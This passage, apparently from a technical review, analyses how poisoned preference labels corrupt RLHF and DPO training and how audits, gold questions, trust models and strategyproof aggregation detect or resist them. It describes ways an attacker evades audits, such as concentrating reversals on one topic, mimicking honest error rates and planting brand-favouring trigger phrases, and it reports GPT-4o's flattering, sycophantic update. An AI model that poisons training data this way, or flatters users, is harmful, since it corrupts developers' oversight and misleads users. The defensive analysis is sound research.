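An attack may still leave a pattern that ordinary mistakes do not, but each such pattern also has an innocent explanation that an auditor has to rule out.

| Feature | Ordinary honest error | Attack | Honest error that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | More common on close pairs | Often present on clear pairs too | Guessing without reading |
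| Direction | Roughly balanced | Favours what the attacker wants | A shared taste for long answers |
| Topic | Spread out | Concentrated on a target | A technical subject few annotators understand |
| Annotator | Most people make some | A few accounts make most | Someone who misread the instructions |
| Timing | Independent | Several accounts change together | New instructions or shared stress |

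Pairs with a large reward gap are especially useful for telling misperceived gaps from random label flips. Suppose one annotator perceives every reward gap at half its true size, while another perceives gaps correctly but has 20% of labels flipped at random. On pairs with a gap of 1, their labels favor the worse response 38% and 36% of the time, respectively, which makes the two annotators hard to tell apart. On pairs with a gap of 5, the rates are 8% and 20%.

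Persistent errors on clear pairs therefore suggest a cause other than difficulty, though that cause may just be guessing. Guessing produces an error rate above 50% only by chance. An annotator who gets 80% of clear pairs wrong is reversing them, whether out of malice or because they misread a button.

### How many reversed labels an audit can detect

Suppose 10,000 labels include 20% honest errors, and an attacker reverses 100 labels. On average, this makes 80 correct labels wrong and corrects 20 wrong ones, so the number of wrong labels rises by only 60.

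| Reversed labels | Labels checked | Share wrong | Standard errors above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | All 10,000 | 20.6% | 1.5 |
| 100 of the 200 on one topic | All 10,000 | 20.6% | 1.5 |
| 100 of the 200 on one topic | The topic's 200 | 50% | 10.6 |

The overall rate is the same in both attacks and would arouse little suspicion. The attack on one topic is obvious only if trusted raters relabel that topic. An attacker who knew which labels were correct could make 70% of them wrong.

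Finding the attacked topic takes a lot of relabelling if there are 50 topics of equal size. Zhang and colleagues suggested relabelling a random 5% of a dataset to estimate its error rate. Here that would check only about ten labels per topic and find about five errors in the attacked topic, compared with about two in each of the others. By chance, one or two of the other topics would also have five or more. Checking 40 labels per topic and investigating any topic with at least 16 errors would catch the attack more than nine times in ten, but it would mean relabelling 2,000 comparisons, a fifth of the dataset.

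These calculations assume that trusted raters always know the right answer. If every pair instead has a reward gap of 1, honest raters disagree with honest labels 39% of the time. Reversing a random half of the topic's labels raises disagreement to 50%, an increase of only 3.1 standard errors even if trusted raters check all 200 labels.

Shared working conditions also make attacks harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula under which $m$ raters with correlation $\rho$ provide as much information as $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho=0.1$, 200 raters count as about ten. If the topic's labels came from such a group, the jump from 20% to 50% would be 2.3 standard errors instead of 10.6.

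### Gold questions

A gold question is a comparison with a known answer that the developer mixes in with the ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary comparisons. In their experiments with paid annotators, such questions revealed careless work better than standard attention checks, which tell people what to answer.

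Questions used to check annotators should have clear answers, because careful annotators disagree on close pairs. An annotator who guesses on half of all comparisons is right 74.5% of the time on questions that careful annotators answer correctly 99% of the time. About 30 such questions are enough to separate the two accuracies by three standard errors. On questions with a reward gap of 1, careful annotators are right 73% of the time and the guesser 62%, so the same separation takes about 160 questions.

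Gold questions work only if annotators treat them like the rest of their work. An attacker who falsifies labels on only one topic can answer everything else honestly and pass without recognizing the gold questions, unless some of them cover that topic.

### Repeated items

A developer can also ask an annotator the same question twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suppose that an annotator judges a comparison carefully with probability $a$ and otherwise tosses a coin. This is the same as random flips at rate $\eta=(1-a)/2$, so someone who guesses on 20% of comparisons has a flip rate of 10%. The two answers agree with probability

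$$\frac12+\frac{a(1-\delta)}2,$$

where $\delta/2$ is the probability that two careful answers differ. If careful answers never change, then $\delta=0$ and the disagreement rate equals $\eta$.

Repeated items can therefore estimate a flip rate as the theorems define it, but only under the strong assumptions that annotators don't remember their earlier answers and that guessing is equally likely on every comparison. The PRISM ratings cast doubt on the second assumption, because the type of instability in them depended strongly on content.

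Expert checks can need many more labels because experts and careful annotators may legitimately disagree. For three of four datasets, Liu, Wang and their co-authors calculate that an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even if the test used the true preference probabilities. Checking that many is hardly practical if an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week.

However, consistency is not evidence of honesty. An attacker who reverses every comparison about a topic gives the same answer each time and gets a perfect consistency score. The model in *How Humans Help LLMs* covers people who try to save effort but not people who want to change the result.

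### Learning how far to trust each annotator

Reliability models estimate annotators' quality from all their labels together, without needing known answers. Crowd-BT, an early method for ranking a fixed list of items, gives each annotator a separate flip rate. For language models, RE-PO estimates annotators' reliability together with the probability that each label is correct, and gives doubtful labels less weight.

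TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), the method of Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, gives annotator $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and learns it together with the reward. The probability that this annotator prefers A to B is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(A)-r(B))\big).$$

A positive trust value means the annotator's choices follow the reward, and a value near zero means they carry little information. A negative value means the annotator reverses preferences, but the method can still learn from these labels by flipping them. Annotators do not have to judge the same pairs.

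The labels alone do not determine who is reversing them. Flipping the signs of the reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so honest annotators and liars could swap roles. TTP starts with a reward of zero and weights everyone equally, so the larger group sets the reward's initial direction. Reliable annotators must therefore outnumber those who reverse their labels, and an attacker with enough accounts could control the majority.

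In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, TTP found the right direction in about 99% of settings. It also outperformed PEBBLE and RIME on four simulated robot tasks. Hosseini and colleagues did not test it on language models.

A single trust value per annotator poorly describes someone who lies selectively. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs, all with a reward gap of 1, and reverses only the 100 labels about one topic. The labels then favor the better response about 685 times instead of 731, so if the reward is otherwise correct, the fitted trust falls from 1 to 0.78. That value also applies to the reversed labels, so the model treats them as nearly as reliable as before.

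### Strategyproof aggregation

A developer can try to remove labelers' incentive to lie instead of detecting their lies. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers $k$ people with different reward functions, each of whom may label according to a false one to influence the policy. The goal is to maximize their average true reward. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others do.

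In one constructed case, a single liar makes an existing method perform almost as badly as possible by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody values. But making a method strategyproof, so that nobody gains by lying, also limits its performance. With $k$ people, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case, or 10% with ten people. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

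One method leaves people a small incentive to lie. It estimates a separate reward for each person, takes the median of each weight across people, and chooses a policy pessimistically. If four people put weights of −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on length and a fifth falsely reports 50, the average is about 10 but the median is 0.1.

The guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust each feature's average independently of the others. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the loss is at most of order

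$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

with $d$ features and $n$ labels per person. With ten features, bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes 1,000 people. Bringing the second down to 0.1 as well then takes a billion labels from each of them. One person must also not be able to open many accounts, since the median protects only against a minority.

### An attacker who imitates honest error

If an attacker's labels have the same distribution as honest ones in everything an auditor observes, no test on those labels can identify the attacker. Liu and colleagues use a standard inequality to show how hard it is to distinguish careful from careless annotators. The same inequality applies to attacks. For any test on $n$ independent labels, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of missing the attack is at least

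$$\frac12\exp(-nD),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence of the attacked label distribution from the honest one. Suppose trusted raters relabel 200 comparisons on a topic with 20% honest errors. If the attack raises the rate to 22%, the two probabilities add up to at least 0.39, even for the best possible test. At 50%, the lower bound is practically zero.

An attacker who imitates honest error can do only limited damage. To stay within two standard errors of the honest error rate on that topic, the attacker can make at most 25.7% of the topic's labels wrong, or about 11 more than usual. If all 200 labels concern the same pair, the recorded preference for the better response falls from 80% to about 74%, and the fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 1.06. Reversing 100 labels would have reduced the gap to zero. The attacker can also hide reversals among close pairs, where honest annotators often disagree,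 but ranking such a pair wrongly reduces reward only slightly.

This limit depends on having enough honest labels to establish what is normal, and a phrase the attacker invented rarely has enough. Suppose the attacker writes ten comparisons containing such a phrase. The two responses in each are equally good, and the attacker always prefers the one that recommends a certain brand. An auditor who relabels them finds no clear mistake. If the choices were random, all ten would favor the brand with a probability of 1 in 1,024. But if an auditor checks 10,000 phrases that each appear in ten such comparisons, about ten will show the same pattern by chance.

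## How far the guarantees apply to real training pipelines

A typical robustness theorem assumes a known limit on corruption, fixed features, good coverage, annotators who share one Bradley–Terry reward, a fixed dataset and nearly exact optimization. Language-model training breaks most of these assumptions at once. A method may still work where its theorem does not apply, so it is important to know how much each broken assumption affects the results.

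### A known limit on corruption

The algorithms of Mandal and colleagues take $\varepsilon$ as an input and use it to set how many comparisons to trim and how large to make the confidence set. Trim-K needs an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips. Audits are a poor source for either number, since their estimates for the same dataset range from 15% to 39%.

Tuning on held-out data doesn't reliably supply the limit $K$ on flipped labels either. When Yang and colleagues chose $K$ this way, it was at least the true number of flips in only 15 of 36 cases, so the guarantee did not apply in the other 21.

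A developer may find it easier to limit an attacker's share of the labels than to measure it. If no account may supply more than 0.1% of the labels and an attacker controls at most five accounts, that attacker's share is at most 0.5%. This limit does not cover honest errors or labels changed by someone who can edit the stored dataset.

### Putting numbers into a bound

Under a low relative condition number, the theorem of Mandal and colleagues requires on the order of $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$ comparisons. With one step ($H=1$), 384 features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is

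$$\frac{384^5}{0.01^3}\approx\frac{8.3\times10^{12}}{10^{-6}}=8.3\times10^{18},$$

before constants and logarithms. If eight billion people each labelled one comparison per second, they would need about 33 years. With the 170,000 comparisons in the helpful–harmless dataset and the same $\varepsilon$, $d^5$ could be at most 0.17, so the condition fails even for a single feature.

The other two coverage conditions have milder requirements.

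| Coverage condition | Order of comparisons required | At d = 384, ε = 0.01, H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage, reward estimate only | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 3.8 million |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | $d^4\nu^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\times10^{14}$ if $\nu=1$ |
| Low relative condition number | $d^5/\varepsilon^3$ | $8\times10^{18}$ |

Uniform coverage with 384 features is impossible under the theorem's conditions once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.2%, so the first row is less encouraging than it looks.

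The theorem gives no guarantee with fewer comparisons than these, but the algorithm may still work. Much of the $d^5$ seems to come from estimating a slope through random perturbations. If the reinforcement-learning routine returns the slope itself, that part of the argument requires only about $dG/f^2$ comparisons, where $G$ bounds the size of the slope and $f$ is the routine's error. With $G=1$ and $f=0.1$, that is 38,400 comparisons, although the routine has its own requirement, shown in the second row.

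More data would not make the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ guarantee useful at this corruption level. With $\alpha=1$ and the constant for the logistic slope at 4, its smallest possible value, the bound on the suboptimality gap is about 180. Rewards in this setting lie between −19.6 and 19.6, so no policy's gap can exceed about 39. The bound drops below 39 only when $\varepsilon$ is under about 0.0003, and at that corruption level the guarantee requires about $2.5\times10^{23}$ comparisons.

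Guarantees against weaker attackers come closer to being useful at realistic dataset sizes. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis of label corruption, the sampling error term is $\sqrt{d/n}$. For 384 features and 170,000 comparisons, this is about 0.05, which is smaller than the corruption term $\sqrt\varepsilon=0.1$. Dataset size is then no longer the main obstacle, but the bound multiplies both terms by at least 78 when $\alpha=1$.

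### Fixed features and linear rewards

Full fine-tuning changes a model's features as well as the weights on them. The nonlinear experiments that accompany Trim-K depart only slightly from the theory's setting. Yang and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden units and only 272 adjustable parameters, and its 32 inputs are random projections of frozen text embeddings.

Under the targeted attack with 30% flips, the policy's divergence from the clean policy was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K without the penalty, and 0.115 for Trim-K with it. At 5% flips, all the penalized methods did worse than plain DPO. Both patterns match the log-linear experiments, so they hold under a small amount of nonlinearity, but this is weak evidence about a model with billions of parameters that also learns its own features.

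The proof fails for such networks because the gradient shift is no longer constant and the loss is generally nonconvex, so its curvature no longer keeps the attacked parameters close to the clean ones.

Trim-K would also take a lot of computation for a large model. Each comparison's score depends on the gradients of two log-probabilities over all the trained parameters, so scoring a dataset once takes roughly as much computation as one pass of training. In the small experiment, the version that updated its scores computed them 20 times.

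Mandal and colleagues leave language models to future work. They expect their uniform-coverage method to extend to more general rewards, but they know of no similar results under weaker coverage. They also note that computing the optimal policy is hard when the reward applies to a whole sequence and can't be split into rewards for single steps. Preference labels for language models usually have this form because annotators judge complete responses.

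Treating a 500-token response as 500 steps would also multiply the largest requirement in the table by $500^{3/2}\approx11{,}000$. Treating the response as one action avoids this, but the theorem in the second row has an extra factor of about $\log^2A$, where $A$ is the number of possible actions. For 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that factor is about 33 million.

### Coverage when the policy and the data change

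Coverage compares the data with the policy of interest, which changes during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this shift among the practical problems of preference data. Suppose the mean squared length difference starts at 0.0025 in both the data and the policy's responses, and training raises it to 0.04 in the policy's responses. The relative condition number for length, $\alpha$, then rises from 1 to 16, which makes an error term of the form $\sqrt{\alpha\varepsilon}$ four times as large.

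The textbook recommends collecting data repeatedly and using adversarial prompts. New comparisons can restore coverage, but then the dataset is no longer fixed, and an attacker can react to earlier versions of the model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes training on a fixed dataset from training on responses newly generated by the current policy or a different one. The offline theorems cover only the fixed dataset, and the online theorems do not cover labels collected in large batches.

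### One population with one reward

Annotators may also want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long, and cites research suggesting that feedback can reflect unresolved disagreement about values.

Such disagreement can look exactly like random flips. Suppose 70% of annotators favour the detailed answer by a reward gap of 2, and the other 30% favour the short one by the same amount. The detailed answer then wins $0.7\times0.88+0.3\times0.12\approx65\%$ of comparisons. If everyone favoured it by 2 and 30% of the labels were flipped, it would win the same share. A developer who ran rDPO with $\eta=0.3$ would recover a gap of 2 and treat the minority's preference as an error.

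*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that annotators' responses often express no genuine preference. Where that is true, there is no true reward $r^*$, so the suboptimality gap, which is defined using $r^*$, has no clear meaning. The objection is strongest for complex, value-laden questions and weaker when annotators check something definite, such as whether an answer contains an arithmetic error.

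### Exact optimization

The stability theorem for Trim-K assumes that every gradient descent step uses the whole dataset. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues used batches of 25,600 comparisons for 100,000 steps, or 16,000 passes over the 160,000 training pairs. Language-model experiments with DPO often run for only one to three passes. A model that stops this early is usually far from the minimum, so results about the minimum may not describe it, though stopping early does limit the memorization of flipped labels.

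The proof by Mandal and colleagues allows trimmed maximum likelihood up to about $L/\varepsilon^2$ rounds of trimming and refitting, where $L$ bounds the length of the feature differences. At $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that could mean 10,000 refits. Each refit takes little compute for logistic regression, but for a large reward model it would be a new training run.

### What laboratories disclose

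OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the clearest recent account of how a laboratory combines feedback. It followed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts, which OpenAI began withdrawing three days after release. Developers first fine-tune the model on good responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's new responses with several weighted reward signals that reflect correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the responses.

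The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This can happen even if every label is correct. Suppose the main signal favours a frank answer by 1 and user ratings favour a flattering one by 1.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined reward favours the frank answer by 0.25. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, it favours the flattering answer by 0.125. At $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy's odds change from 12 to 1 for the frank answer to 3.5 to 1 for the flattering one.

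OpenAI does not explain in this account how it collects or checks preference labels, how many come from AI judges, or what weights it uses. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has sections on training data and process and on crowd workers, but both fit on one page, which leaves little room for details such as error rates by topic. Outsiders cannot estimate $\varepsilon$ or coverage from either document.

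Some training signals involve no comparisons. For mathematics and code, the survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues describes rewards based on whether the final answer matches a known one or the program passes its tests. In a simple version, the model trains only on solutions with correct answers, all weighted equally, even if some reached the answer through flawed reasoning. The survey also covers reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the preference judgements. Theorems about corrupted comparisons can apply to those labels, but a single judge's systematic mistakes may affect a large share of them.

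| Training stage | Source of feedback | Coverage by theorems on corrupted comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses | None |
| Fitting a reward model | Comparisons by people or AI | Mainly linear rewards |
| Offline DPO | Comparisons by people or AI | Mainly log-linear policies |
| Reinforcement learning on new responses | Scores from a reward model | Linear rewards, with special algorithms |
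| Training on verifiable rewards | Answer keys and tests | None |
| Combining reward signals | Weights chosen by developers | None |

The theorems take the reference policy as given, but an attack on an earlier stage can also change this starting point for preference training. If corrupted example responses raise the reference policy's log-odds for a bad answer by 3, the later reward must favour the good answer by $3\beta$ just to cancel the change.

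### What carries over from the theory

The theory's mechanisms are a stronger reason to use it than its bounds. For example, limiting the influence of each comparison has a simple justification for any network. If a developer clips each comparison's gradient to length $c$, reversing $K$ of $n$ labels changes the average gradient at any given parameters by at most $2cK/n$, which is $0.02c$ when 1% of labels are reversed.

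In the earlier example, an attacker added 100 comparisons with unusually large length differences. Clipping every gradient to 0.05, the largest a clean comparison can produce, would reduce the false weight on length from about 2.0 to about 0.8. That is the same damage 100 ordinary flips would do, so clipping removes only the extra influence the attacker gained from the large length differences.

The argument for relying on the guarantees covers only the gradient. In a nonconvex model, small gradient differences can grow into large differences between policies, so the developer still doesn't know how much reward an attacker could remove. The theory's design rules can also conflict, because Trim-K deletes comparisons that may add the most coverage.

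Trusted evaluations have a similar limit, because they help only if they test the behaviour that has changed. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It has since said it will add one and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

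### What a developer can justify today

If label errors seem random and uncommon, ordinary DPO with few passes over the data is a reasonable starting point. A developer considering a more complicated method needs to test it on their own data. They can flip some labels at random in one copy of the dataset, flip labels on a single topic in another, and train with and without the method on each. Accuracy on trusted comparisons then shows whether the method helped, provided those comparisons include the topic with flipped labels. With 2,000 trusted comparisons and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a one-point gain in a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

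The developer can also cap the number of labels from each account, record who supplied each label, and collect new comparisons when the policy starts producing different kinds of responses. The final tests should follow the last training stage, because later rewards can undo the effects of preference training.

These steps would support a claim that the model resisted particular attacks at particular rates, but not that it is provably robust to 1% corruption or free of trigger backdoors. A developer who needs a proof could train a linear reward on frozen features, where the linearity assumption holds and near-exact optimization is practical. The proof would still depend on coverage and the Bradley–Terry model, and it would apply only to the reward estimate, not to a neural policy later trained to maximize it.
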